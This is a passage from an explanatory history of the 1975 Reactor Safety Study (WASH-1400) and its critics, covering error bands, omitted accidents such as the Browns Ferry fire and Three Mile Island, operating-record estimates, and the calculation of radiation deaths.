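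These statements are consistent, because the committee could judge the range too narrow without knowing where the right answer lies. Suppose a man paces out a field and reports that it is 200 metres long, give or take one metre. Anyone who knows how much a person's stride varies can tell that one metre is too small an allowance, even without knowing whether the field is longer or shorter than 200 metres. To suggest a better allowance, they would have to find out how much this man's stride varies.

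The Lewis Committee could show that WASH-1400 had left out real sources of error, which was enough to reject its error bound of a factor of 5. To calculate a new bound, the committee would have needed to know the size of each omitted error, and for many of them the data did not exist.

The Lewis Committee could not correct the study's central estimate because it had found errors in both directions. The study team's treatment of common cause failures, and the possibility that it had missed some accidents, suggested that the estimate was too low. But the team had also often chosen cautious values for uncertain quantities, as regulators do, and had given little credit to operators' ability to improvise during an accident, both of which would make the estimate too high. The committee regarded the omission of operators' improvisation as a major source of pessimism, but could not weigh it against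 the other errors.

The verdict was still a judgment, and the committee did not calculate a wider band to support it. It carries some weight because the NRC had deliberately chosen both critics and defenders of the study as members. One member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, went further than the rest, doubting that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a melt was well below the limit set by operating experience.

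The NRC accepted the findings in a policy statement of January 1979, which its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The commission no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff not to compare this risk with other risks without also indicating the wide range of uncertainty, and not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. The staff could still use the probabilities to compare one design with another if they took the committee's criticisms into account. An error that affects both designs equally cancels out in such a comparison.

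### How a wider band raises the average

The one-in-20,000 figure was close to a median. Some critics objected that the team should have reported the mean, and some readers had mistaken the medians for means. Lewis and colleagues thought this should not have become a major issue. A reader who knows the median and the spread can calculate the mean. But the committee itself found the published spread too narrow, so a mean calculated from it would be too low unless the median was too high by enough to compensate.

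An error factor of 5 makes the mean about 1.6 times the median, by the lognormal formula in the first section. In the table, the median stays at one in 20,000 per reactor-year and only the error factor changes.

| Error factor | 90% range | Mean ÷ median | Mean | Chance that the true rate is above one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 | 1.6 | 1 in 12,400 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 7,500 | 1.6% |
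| 30 | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 670 | 8.5 | 1 in 2,400 | 7% |

The mean is the right number for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the losses it would prevent. Suppose a melt would cost $10 billion and a new cooling system would halve the chance of one. An analyst using the median would value the system at $250,000 a year. An analyst using the mean would value it at about $400,000 a year if the error factor is 5, $670,000 if it is 10, and $2.1 million if it is 30. The median is the same in all three cases, but a system that costs $1 million a year is worth buying only in the third.

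A regulator who wants to be confident that the melt rate is below some limit also needs to know how wide the error band is. If the limit is one in 1,000, the study's band implies a chance of about one in 900 that a plant exceeds it. An error factor of 30 would raise that chance to about one in 14.

The figure of 8.5 is probably somewhat too high, because almost a third of that mean comes from melt rates above one in 100 per reactor-year. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, and at a rate of one in 100 the chance of this would be only 5%. Taking this record into account would therefore reduce the weight on such high rates and lower the mean. At an error factor of 10, less than 1% of the mean comes from these rates, so the record makes little difference.

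Rasmussen's team had argued that a risk study could often tolerate errors of a factor of 10 or more. This is reasonable when comparing reactors with dangers thousands of times more likely, but not when making the decision about the cooling system, because increasing the error factor from 10 to 30 reverses that decision.

### The industry's reply

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) answered the committee in a report that compared the Lewis review with EPRI's earlier reviews of the study. It agreed with the committee on most issues but disagreed about the central estimate. According to EPRI, the study's results were too optimistic by less than a factor of 4, if at all, and were probably far too pessimistic. EPRI's most likely value for the mean was one-twelfth of the study's.

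EPRI also concluded that the study's error bars, which it took to run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, were too small by a factor of 13. If that factor multiplies the error factor, the error factor rises from 5 to 65. If it multiplies the ratio between the top and bottom of the band, that ratio rises from 25 to 325 and the error factor rises to about 18. Either way, EPRI supported the committee's main finding and gave the kind of number the committee had felt unable to give.

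*WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, a later paper in *Nuclear Technology* (1981), defended a similar limit on how optimistic the study could have been. It argued that the median could not be too low by more than a factor of 4, and that the uncertainty could not grow by more than a factor of 4. Even a fourfold increase in the uncertainty would turn the factor of 5 into 20. The paper also reported EPRI's view that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated", which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 13.

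The paper based its argument on operating experience. It compared the study's prediction with the records of US commercial reactors, then with those of similar reactors worldwide, and finally with those of the worldwide reactors and the US Navy's combined. It also took into account the further experience the industry expected to accumulate.

Reactor operation without a melt can put an upper limit on the melt rate. Four times the study's median is one melt in 5,000 reactor-years, and ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 reactor-years without a melt. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues counted some 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors and about 2,000 for the Navy. At that confidence, the commercial record alone gives an upper limit of 200 times the median, and the two records together give one of about 26 times. A limit of four times the median therefore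 requires much more operating experience, a lower level of confidence, or further assumptions.

Most of the reactor experience in the committee's count also came from the Navy, and Lewis and colleagues had questioned whether it applied to commercial plants. Naval reactors differ from commercial ones in size, design and use, so a good naval record is weaker evidence about plants like Surry.

EPRI's reply concerns the centre of the range, which the committee had left open. The committee had never claimed that the study was too optimistic, so the reply does not rebut it. The reply was also not a fully independent check, because Science Applications, the firm that carried out the comparison for EPRI, had analysed data and calculated probabilities for the original study's fault trees and event trees.

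## Accidents the study set aside, and what operating experience later showed

An accident that analysts leave out of their event and fault trees adds nothing to the calculated frequency of a core melt or to its error band. Rasmussen's team left out some accidents because they seemed too rare to matter and others because nobody could quantify them. The team may also have failed to think of some. A fire at an Alabama reactor in 1975 and a stuck valve at a Pennsylvania reactor in 1979 tested whether these omissions mattered.

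### How complete a tree has to be

Lewis and colleagues estimated that a real plant has perhaps billions of paths from a first fault to a final outcome. No analyst can list them all, and they thought it superficial to dismiss the study for that reason. They asked instead whether the missing accidents were important, and called an omission significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. To change the chance of a core melt that much, the missing accidents would together have to add at least another one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

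The team might have missed accidents on that scale because they did not know the plants well enough, or because they stopped calculating too soon. They had defended their cut-off with rough estimates of how many sequences they had dropped and how likely each one was. The committee had no reason to doubt the result but had not verified it. The check matters because negligible sequences can add up. If a team dropped 100,000 sequences, each with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year, their combined chance would be one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is twice the study's whole estimate.

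The committee also considered accidents in which faults on several trees combine without a shared starting event. The study had found some of these. Joining the trees produces another event tree, so the method could handle such accidents, provided that an analyst thought of them.

The committee's members disagreed about whether the study team had missed important accidents. In the three years since the study, engineers had recalculated several accident sequences, but nobody had found a new one that doubled or tripled the risk. Some members still felt a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others were reassured by the operating record. They reasoned that if unknown accidents made melts much more likely than the study estimated, incidents that went part of the way to a melt should already have started to appear. Nobody had recognized any, with the possible exception of Browns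 Ferry. These members concluded that unknown accidents might raise the estimate slightly, or by a small factor, but not by a factor of ten or more.

To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose that for every melt there are 100 incidents that go part of the way to one. If the true rate were one melt in 2,000 reactor-years, the 300 reactor-years that the largest commercial reactors had run would have produced about 15 such incidents. At the study's rate, they would have produced one or two. That difference is large enough to notice, but only if engineers recognize that the incidents went part of the way to a melt.

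Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could show the melt rate to be well below the limit set by experience, whether the paths to a melt were known or unknown. That limit was about one in 100, or 200 times the study's figure, and only the study's event and fault trees supported the lower number. He objected to others' confidence that the true rate was far below one in 100, but he did not claim that it was close to that limit.

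### Sabotage, war and bad workmanship

The study did not calculate the risk of sabotage. The Lewis committee thought this was right, because nobody could estimate the probability with any confidence. According to other analyses the study team cited, thick pipes, heavy shielding and automatic shutdown systems protect a plant against saboteurs as well as accidents. The committee added that a saboteur would find it much easier to force a long and expensive shutdown than to melt the core.

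The committee was more concerned about conventional war. It thought that in regions where war was a real possibility, damaged reactors could add substantially to the danger to the public, and that engineers should design and site plants there differently. The figure of one in 20,000 therefore covers only accidents in peacetime. Anyone who reads it as the chance of a melt from any cause is assuming that the chance of a deliberate melt is small, but the study did not calculate that chance.

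Design defects are harder to set aside, because they can cause failures in ordinary operation. A record of past component failures reflects a defect only if the defect has already caused some of them. The committee's example was the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted apart in a moderate wind. Many other suspension bridges would fail the same way, but only in much stronger winds, so no one could have predicted the collapse from their good records.

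Similar defects had turned up in reactors. At Surry, engineers found that the water pressure at the inlets of some emergency pumps was lower than the manufacturer specified. At other plants, electrical equipment inside the containment building could not reliably withstand the steam and heat of the accident it was meant to control. A pump or switch with such a fault can pass routine tests for years and then fail in an accident.

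Inspections are supposed to catch these faults. The study team drafted a section on inspection and quality control but left it out of the final report, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, accused them of suppressing it. A team member named Gilbert had written in internal memoranda that the team could either look only for evidence that inspections worked or start from the deficiencies that inspectors had found, and he recommended the second approach. He later told the committee that leaving the section out had been the right decision, because opponents could have misused its facts. The study's leaders gave a different reason, saying that the section was not relevant to the task for which it had been written.

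The committee rejected the charge of dishonesty but strongly disapproved that the team had seriously considered the first approach. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the review too.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final study appeared, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. Builders had broken the rules by running the cables of duplicate safety systems too close together, so a single fire disabled systems meant to back each other up. Lewis and colleagues called it the most serious accident yet at an American commercial reactor of this general type.

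The reactor had shut down, but its core was still boiling off water that operators had to replace. To do so, they needed to keep the pressure low by releasing steam through relief valves. Seven of the eleven valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. That left only a small pump, designed for the control rods, to supply water, and it could not have kept up for long. Workers repaired the valves in time, and the core did not melt.

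Rasmussen's team analysed the fire in an appendix and calculated that, once it had started, the chance of a core melt was one in 300. Part of the calculation concerned the last four relief valves. Had they failed earlier, when the core was hotter and boiling off water faster, the danger would have been greater. On the exponential curve described in the previous section, with the one observed failure time *t*₀ as its average, the chance that the valves fail before a time *t* is

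P = 1 − e^(−t/t₀)

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives 1 − 1/e, or 63%, so the team's model gave a 63% chance that the valves would have failed before five and a half hours. It would have given the same figure if they had failed after two hours or after twenty, because the figure depends only on the choice of curve.

The committee knew that the valves had failed because they ran out of compressed air. The air came from a shared tank, which operators had emptied by opening and closing the valves so often. The time of failure therefore depended on how much air the tank held and how quickly the operators used it. Lewis and colleagues compared this to a car that ran out of petrol after 250 miles on a full tank. The exponential model would give the car about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank.

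The committee argued that whether the fire was a near miss depends on how much chance was involved. A meteorite that lands a hundred yards away is a near miss because chance decided where it fell. The committee did not count cars passing within five feet on a two-way street as near misses, because drivers are steering them and the gap alone does not show how often drivers cross the centre line. It found few random elements in the events at Browns Ferry, and none that dominated. It declined to say whether one in 300 was more accurate than the figures others had calculated.

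Fire's share of the risk depends heavily on that number, as a rough calculation shows. American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years when the study appeared, with one fire of this severity. If such fires happen once in 200 reactor-years and one in 300 leads to a melt, they add one melt in 60,000 reactor-years. That is a third of the study's total, which is below the committee's threshold of a factor of two. If one fire in 100 leads to a melt, fires add one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, doubling the total and reaching the threshold. The study could therefore safely treat fire as a minor cause only if the figure from the disputed appendix was right to within a factor of three and one fire in 200 reactor-years was not an unusually low count.

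The study had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. Lewis and colleagues did not treat this as proof of a serious omission, because when many unlikely things can happen, one of them often does. A bridge hand of 13 spades may make the newspaper, although it is no less likely than any other specific hand. But they were not convinced that the contribution from fires was negligible. Fires are also hard to represent on an event tree with only two branches at each point, since they vary in size and in how soon someone puts them out.

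### Earthquakes

Analysts call fires, floods and earthquakes external events because they do not start with a fault in the plant's own systems. The study concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk, since a severe one was unlikely at any given site and a well-built plant would probably survive it.

The team assumed that an earthquake would melt the core only if it disabled at least two safety systems. They used the discredited square-root method to calculate the chance of losing one particular pair, but forgot to multiply by the number of possible pairs. A plant with *n* systems has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten systems, so this mistake alone could make the estimate up to 45 times too low. The committee did not say how many systems the correct calculation should include.

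The team had also treated a large earthquake as if all its energy came from the nearest point on a fault. Lewis and colleagues called this "surely wrong", because very large earthquakes release energy along a long section of the fault, while small ones are more local. In August 1978, while the committee was finishing its report, a magnitude 5.1 earthquake shook Lewis's home in Santa Barbara, about 10 kilometres from the epicentre, but people another 20 kilometres away hardly felt it.

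In 1976 T. Hsieh and David Okrent, two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, independently recalculated the study's estimate of earthquake risk. They looked in more detail at how a plant responds to different levels of shaking, and they allowed for mistakes in design and construction, which can use up much of the safety margin that engineers believe a building has. Contrary to the study, they found that on these assumptions earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The committee could not say which estimate was right, because nobody had done a detailed enough analysis. NUREG-1150 later calculated the risk from earthquakes and fires in full for two plants.

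### Operators as a cause and as a cure

A worker can start a reactor accident by mistake, as at Browns Ferry, or can leave a valve in the wrong position during maintenance, so that a safety system fails when needed. During the accident, operators can make things worse by misreading the situation, but they can also save the plant by following their procedures or inventing new ones.

The operators at Browns Ferry did all of these things. They made mistakes, such as waiting too long to use water on the fire, but Lewis and colleagues concluded that human intervention had saved the reactor. The reviewers thought the study had underrated this ability, which would make its risk estimate too high. They also suspected that it had overlooked some accidents in which a mistake would have serious consequences, which would make the estimate too low.

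The invented plant from the first section shows how far each could move the result. Its core melts about twice in a million reactor-years. If operators who had lost both safety systems could find another source of water nine times in ten, the rate would fall to two in ten million. Suppose instead that, once in every 100 times the backup pumps start, the operators wrongly decide that the reactor has enough water and switch them off. In half of those cases, the same belief also keeps them from opening the valve of the water tank, so it disables both systems at once, as the failure of a shared power supply could. This mistake alone would cause a melt about once in 2,000 reactor-years (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5), 250 times the original rate.

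Rasmussen's team had little evidence for such numbers and took much of what they used from other industries or from expert opinion. Timing was also hard to model, because an operator may have only a few minutes in which an action will help, and event trees represent time poorly.

The analysis of human error was the least checked part of the study. The committee was surprised that so few outside comments dealt with human error, given how much the result depended on it. None of the committee's members specialized in the subject. The experts it asked agreed that the team had done well with weak data, but nobody had carried out a proper review. The committee could not tell whether the analysis was as accurate as the study claimed its overall result was.

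### Three Mile Island

The committee's September 1978 report complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators had given high enough priority to small leaks, transients and human errors, which the study had found to be important causes of risk. According to Wellock, General Electric had already argued in the 1960s that the AEC's standard list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could lead to serious ones. But the nuclear industry had been confident that emergency cooling would work, and its trade association said at the time that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

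On 28 March 1979, six months after the committee reported, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurized water reactor in Pennsylvania. This was an ordinary transient. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed.

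Backup feedwater pumps started, but workers had left two valves on the pumps' lines shut, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. The emergency cooling pumps also started automatically. The operators saw the water level rising in one part of the system, concluded that there was too much water, and sharply cut the flow from these pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. By then water no longer covered the top of the core, and about half of the core eventually melted. The containment building held, and little radioactive material escaped.

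The accident at Three Mile Island involved every cause the committee had listed: a transient, a small leak and human error. Wellock credits the study with identifying the main weaknesses behind the accident, and writes that the NRC afterwards applied the study's insights in regulations. The committee had also expressed a high regard for operators and thought they would probably do better than the study assumed, but the accident gave much less support to this view. Operators shut off most of the cooling water that the plant's equipment was supplying, though they also ended the leak by closing a second valve.

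The study's trees included part of the sequence. For Surry, the team had considered a transient in which a relief valve opens and fails to close, and the transient becomes a small loss-of-coolant accident. They had also modelled maintenance workers leaving valves in the wrong position. But operators destroyed the core by deliberately switching off a system that was working. The trees mostly allowed for operators failing to do something necessary, and gave little room to deliberate actions of this kind.

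The study's choice of plants also mattered. Babcock & Wilcox built the reactor at Three Mile Island, while Westinghouse built Surry's. The steam generators in the Babcock & Wilcox design held less water, so a loss of feedwater raised the pressure faster and was more likely to open the relief valve. An analyst drawing the same trees for a Babcock & Wilcox plant would have given this kind of leak more weight.

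A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that, on the study's figures, an accident like this one should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. This can be true of the stuck valve and the leak but not of a melt, because at the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years is only 2%.

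The Three Mile Island accident also weakened an argument that had reassured some committee members, that unknown kinds of accidents would already have given some warning. A warning had come in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which, like Three Mile Island, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, and operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. Some of the manufacturer's engineers understood the danger, but their warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The committee was already at work at the time of the Davis-Besse incident, and a year later it reported that any such warnings had so far escaped recognition.

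### Counting accidents that almost happened

One accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, so analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also counted precursors, incidents that might have become accidents. For each precursor, they estimated the probability that it would have led to severe core damage, given the usual failure rates of the remaining safety systems. Ten precursors with a one-in-ten chance each would count as much as one accident. Dividing the sum of these probabilities by the number of reactor-years gives an estimated rate.

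Joseph Minarick and Christina Kukielka published the results for the NRC in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1969–1979* (1982). They searched about 19,400 reports that plant owners had sent to regulators and found 169 precursors in 432 reactor-years. They estimated a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. This is roughly 35 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's median for core melts, and well above the top of its error band, one in 4,000 reactor-years.

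Much of the estimate came from a few events. Three Mile Island alone, as one accident in 432 reactor-years, gives a rate of 2.3 in 1,000 reactor-years. The fire at Browns Ferry was another large contributor. The Oak Ridge analysts put the chance that it would have led to core damage above one in ten, at least 30 times the study's figure. If they were right, fires far exceeded the committee's threshold for a significant omission.

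The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities had founded after Three Mile Island, reviewed the same incidents and estimated a rate about 30 times lower. That would put it between about one in 18,000 and one in 7,000, close to the original study. The institute argued that Oak Ridge had used standard event trees that left out equipment at particular plants and actions operators could have taken to recover. The two groups disagreed about what would have happened after each incident. Precursors provide many more events to study than accidents do, but estimating the risk from each one still requires an event tree and a judgment about what the operators would have done.

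### What the world record can say

By the mid-2020s, the world's nuclear power plants had run for about 20,000 reactor-years. In that time there were two accidents much larger than Three Mile Island. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded during a test. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the tsunami that followed flooded its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had listed both earthquakes and tsunamis among the events that could disable many systems at once.

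Two recent estimates from this record give similar rates, though one counts melted reactors and the other counts accidents. In *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (2012), Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four melted reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years, or roughly one per 3,600 reactor-years. They left out Three Mile Island because it released so little radioactive material. In *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents.

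Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette reached a different conclusion about learning in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). They studied a much larger set of events, including many without a core melt, and measured them by cost. The rate of events costing more than $20 million fell considerably after Chernobyl. But the costliest accidents were larger than the pattern of the smaller ones would suggest, so a decline in minor accidents is weak evidence that major ones have also become rarer.

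The result in the table depends on what one counts. The intervals assume that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, and they exclude early experimental reactors and prototypes, some of which also had fuel melt.

| Record | Count | Reactor-years | Rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969–1979 | 1 accident | 432 | 1 in 432 | 1 in 8,400 to 1 in 91 |
| United States, to the mid-2020s | 1 accident | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 97,000 to 1 in 1,050 |
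| World, each site counted once | 3 accidents | about 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 2,600 |
| World, each reactor counted | 5 reactors | about 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,900 |

The last row makes the record look more precise than it is because it counts the three melts at Fukushima separately, though one tsunami caused them all. Treating them as independent repeats the mistake the study made with its control rods. The third row is the safer guide to how often such accidents begin. The fourth is closer to what the study tried to calculate, the chance that a given reactor melts, but its true interval is wider than the one shown.

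The study's figure of one in 20,000 lies just inside the interval in the third row. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 8%. The worldwide operating record suggests, but does not prove, that the study's median was too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five. A rate of one in 4,000, the top of the study's band, fits the record well.

The American record is the fairer test, since the study covered only American plants. It shows one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. That is not surprising at the study's rate, which gives a 22% chance of at least one. It is harder to reconcile with the Electric Power Research Institute's most likely mean, which works out at about one melt in 150,000 reactor-years and gives about a 3% chance.

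None of these counts can be used to confirm a figure for a particular plant. Suppose the world has 400 reactors. At 360 of them a melt happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, and at the other 40, which stand behind low sea walls or have a poor design, once in 700 reactor-years. The average is about one in 6,600 reactor-years, almost exactly the observed world rate, but it is 15 times too high for most plants and nine times too low for the dangerous ones. Three accidents are too few to show whether real reactors are divided this way.

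The plant's own record doesn't help either. Sixty years without a core melt at one reactor establishes, at 95% confidence, only that its melt rate is below about one in 20 per year. Plants also change over such a period, especially after an accident. Owners rebuilt control rooms and retrained operators after Three Mile Island, and many added emergency power supplies and flood protection after Fukushima. Much of the world record therefore comes from reactors that no longer exist in the same form, and anyone who wants a number for a reactor running today still has to build event trees and fault trees for it.

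## Estimates of deaths and how they were presented

Event trees and fault trees give the chance that a core melts, but most melts would harm nobody outside the plant. The Reactor Safety Study's Executive Summary gives less than one death as the most likely result of a core melt. The danger to the public comes from the few melts that release a large amount of radioactive material, so Rasmussen's team needed a second calculation to estimate how many people those melts would kill.

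### From a melted core to a death toll

The calculation starts with the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive release, which analysts call the source term. The radioactive material in the fuel includes iodine, caesium, strontium, and the gases krypton and xenon. When the fuel melts, some of this material escapes into the containment building, where water sprays and filters catch part of it and more settles on the walls and floors. The team expected that in most cases the molten fuel would eventually melt through the concrete floor, and that the soil below would trap most of the remaining material. In less likely accidents, high pressure or flying debris breaks the building open and much more material escapes into the air.

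The wind then carries the material over the surrounding country, and people receive a radiation dose from the passing cloud, the air they breathe, contaminated ground and food. The team used weather records from reactor sites and population figures from the census. To estimate how many people would get away in time, they used records of evacuations in emergencies that did not involve reactors.

The last step is to estimate deaths from the doses. A very high dose kills within weeks by destroying the bone marrow, and the study counted deaths within about a year as early deaths. A lower dose slightly raises a person's chance of dying of cancer decades later. Analysts usually estimate these later cancers from the total dose to everyone exposed, measured in person-rems. One person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person. Suppose a million person-rems cause 100 fatal cancers.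 If 10,000 people receive 10 rems each, the total is 100,000 person-rems, which would be expected to cause ten fatal cancers. If a million people receive a tenth of a rem each, the total and the expected number of cancers are the same. Nobody dies early in either case. An accident can therefore cause many cancers far from the plant, where no one is in danger of early death.

The invented plant from the first section shows how the probabilities combine. Its core melts twice in a million reactor-years. Suppose one melt in ten breaks the containment building open, and the wind blows towards the nearest town a tenth of the time. The chance of a large release over the town is then 0.000002 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 50 million per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team did this for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives these results for early deaths:

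| Early deaths | Chance per reactor-year | Share of core melts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 150 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3,300 (the largest value reported) | about 1 in a billion | 1 in 50,000 |

The last column divides each chance by the study's one in 20,000 for a core melt. An error in the chance of a melt therefore carries through to every line of the table, and any error in the later steps adds to it. The notes to the Executive Summary's graphs give an uncertainty of a factor of 4 either way in the number of early deaths, in addition to the factor of 5 in the probabilities.

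### What the AEC's regulators and the physicists found

The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) reviewed the draft internally in November 1974. They agreed with its overall conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought it too pessimistic about the chance of a core melt and too optimistic in parts of the consequence calculation. They found little attempt to account systematically for uncertainty in the releases or in the effects on people, and no calculation to support the draft's error range for its final risk figures.

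They also noticed that the team had calculated releases only for accidents that began with a large pipe break. The team then fitted all other accidents into the same categories, although smaller breaks and transients caused most of the melts. A release depends partly on how long the material stays in the building before it escapes, and that time can differ between a sudden large break and a slow loss of cooling.

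An outside group recalculated part of the study. The American Physical Society had assembled a dozen physicists, chemists and engineers to spend a year on reactor safety, and the AEC and the National Science Foundation paid for the work. The group presented its report in April 1975, and Physics Today printed its summary that July in *Nuclear reactor safety*.

The group had no confidence in the draft's absolute probabilities, but it lacked the resources to recalculate the chance of a core melt. It also did not study early deaths independently. It did recalculate the long-term harm, using the draft's own release estimates and the same basic references on the biological effects of radiation, and found "substantially larger long-term consequences" than the draft had.

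An outside group recalculated one part of the estimate. Both calculations started with the same amount of radioactive material and relied on the same basic evidence about what radiation does to the body, so the gap must have come mainly from the steps in between: where the material goes, how long people remain exposed to it, and how many of them the analyst counts. If the group had also chosen its own releases and cancer rates, readers could not have told which choice made the difference. But because it used the same inputs, the group's result would share any error in the releases or in the biological references.

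Harold Lewis chaired the study group, and two of its other members, Robert Budnitz and Frank von Hippel, later joined him on the Lewis Committee. Three of the seven people who reviewed the final study for the NRC had already taken part in a critical report on the draft. They knew the subject unusually well, but the committee's doubts about the study are not fully independent of the physicists'.

### The dose that kills

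To estimate early deaths, an analyst has to know how much radiation kills a person. Specialists summarize this by the dose that kills half of the people exposed within 60 days. Rasmussen's team measured it in rads, a unit of the energy that radiation deposits in tissue, and used three values that depended on medical care:

| Treatment | Dose that kills half within 60 days |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 340 rads |
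| Supportive (careful hospital care) | 510 rads |
| "Heroic" (such as bone marrow transplants) | 1,050 rads |

The team based its estimates on 510 rads, assuming that hospitals across the country would take in the victims. Lewis and colleagues thought this likely, but noted that nobody had demonstrated such an effort or even planned it well. With only minimal treatment, there would be about three times as many early deaths. Large accidents are also the most likely to overwhelm the hospitals.

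The committee consulted specialists and found the evidence on the lethal dose weak. The most useful human data came from accidents and from the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Animal experiments suggested that the lethal dose might be lower for people who received radiation both from outside the body and from material they inhaled or swallowed. The committee considered 510 rads as reasonable as any other value for people given supportive treatment, but the specialists' values ranged from about 400 to 600. Using 400 rads would double the study's estimate of early deaths, and using 600 would halve it.

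A doubling is within the factor of 4 that the study allowed, but that factor also had to cover errors in the release, the weather and the evacuation. Under the third section's rule for combining independent error factors, a factor of 2 for the lethal dose leaves a combined factor of only about 3.3 for everything else.

### Counting later cancers

The study's figures for later cancers were much larger than those for early deaths. For an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year, the Executive Summary gives 170 additional cancers a year among 10 million exposed people, who would normally have about 17,000 a year. This 1% increase would be hard to detect in health records, as the study team said, but if it lasted for 30 years, it would total about 5,100 additional cancers.

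Two models were in use for estimating cancers from radiation. In the absolute-risk model, a dose adds a fixed number of cancers a year, whatever the normal rate, while in the relative-risk model it raises the normal rate by a fixed percentage. Suppose a group normally has 1,000 cancer deaths a year and radiation has been adding 10, which fits both models. When the normal number rises to 3,000 a year as the group ages, the relative-risk model gives 30 additional deaths a year. The absolute-risk model still gives 10, and none once the effect of the radiation has worn off.

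Rasmussen's team used the absolute-risk model. According to the Lewis Committee, the relative-risk model would give about 1.5 times as many cancers if the effect lasted 30 years, and four times as many if it lasted for life. Researchers could not yet tell from records of bomb survivors and uranium miners which model was right, because most of these people were still alive. Leukaemia seemed to become less frequent after about 30 years, as the absolute-risk model assumes, but many other cancers did not. The committee, which had no biologists, declined to choose between the models, but it criticized the team for not allowing for the possibility that the relative-risk model was right for some cancers.

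A second dispute concerned radiation received slowly. After an accident, many people would receive small doses over months or years, which might do less harm than the same total dose received at once. On its medical panel's advice, the team treated slow doses as less harmful for most cancers, in some cases only one-fifth as harmful. The team's main starting point was a 1972 report in which the National Academy of Sciences used a single value for all doses, though the Academy acknowledged that this might overstate the harm of slow doses. Most specialists the committee consulted favoured some reduction but disagreed about its size. Others would have made none, which could raise the estimated harm from slow doses as much as fivefold. The team's upper-limit calculation did cover this view, since it made no reduction.

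The Reactor Safety Study treated radioactive iodine as one-tenth as harmful to the thyroid as the same dose of X-rays, based on a study that had found few thyroid growths in people exposed to iodine. The Lewis Committee noted that the doses might have been high enough to destroy the gland, in which case the low number of growths would not show that iodine was less harmful. The committee asked for a further review.

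The committee concluded that, across most of the range of scholarly opinion, the true number of later cancers might be about five times the study's value, and certainly not more than ten times. Multiplying the total of 5,100 by five gives about 25,000. The committee had declined to give a better error band for the chance of a melt, but it could give a number here because specialists had already published competing models and it only had to see how far apart their results were.

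### A narrow panel and a narrow range

Lewis and colleagues attributed the study's narrow range for health effects to the choice of experts. The committee did not doubt the honesty of the eminent medical advisers, but the advisers' views did not cover the full range of scholarly opinion.

As an invented example, suppose seven specialists would estimate 20, 50, 80, 100, 130, 200 and 500 fatal cancers per million person-rems. If an agency appoints only the middle three, the highest estimate on its panel is about 1.6 times the lowest, compared with 25 times among all seven. The median is 100 in both groups, so readers could not detect the problem from the panel's central estimate. Even if every adviser is candid, the published range will be far too narrow, because it reflects only the disagreement among the people the agency invited.

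Many of the study's advisers had also served on the committees that set radiation limits, where experts rightly lean towards caution when they are unsure. The study asked them for realistic estimates instead, and the Lewis Committee thought this was a considerable challenge for people used to setting limits. Years of shared committee work might also lead experts to rely on the same evidence, in which case their agreement would support the estimates less than it seems to.

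### Strontium in a river

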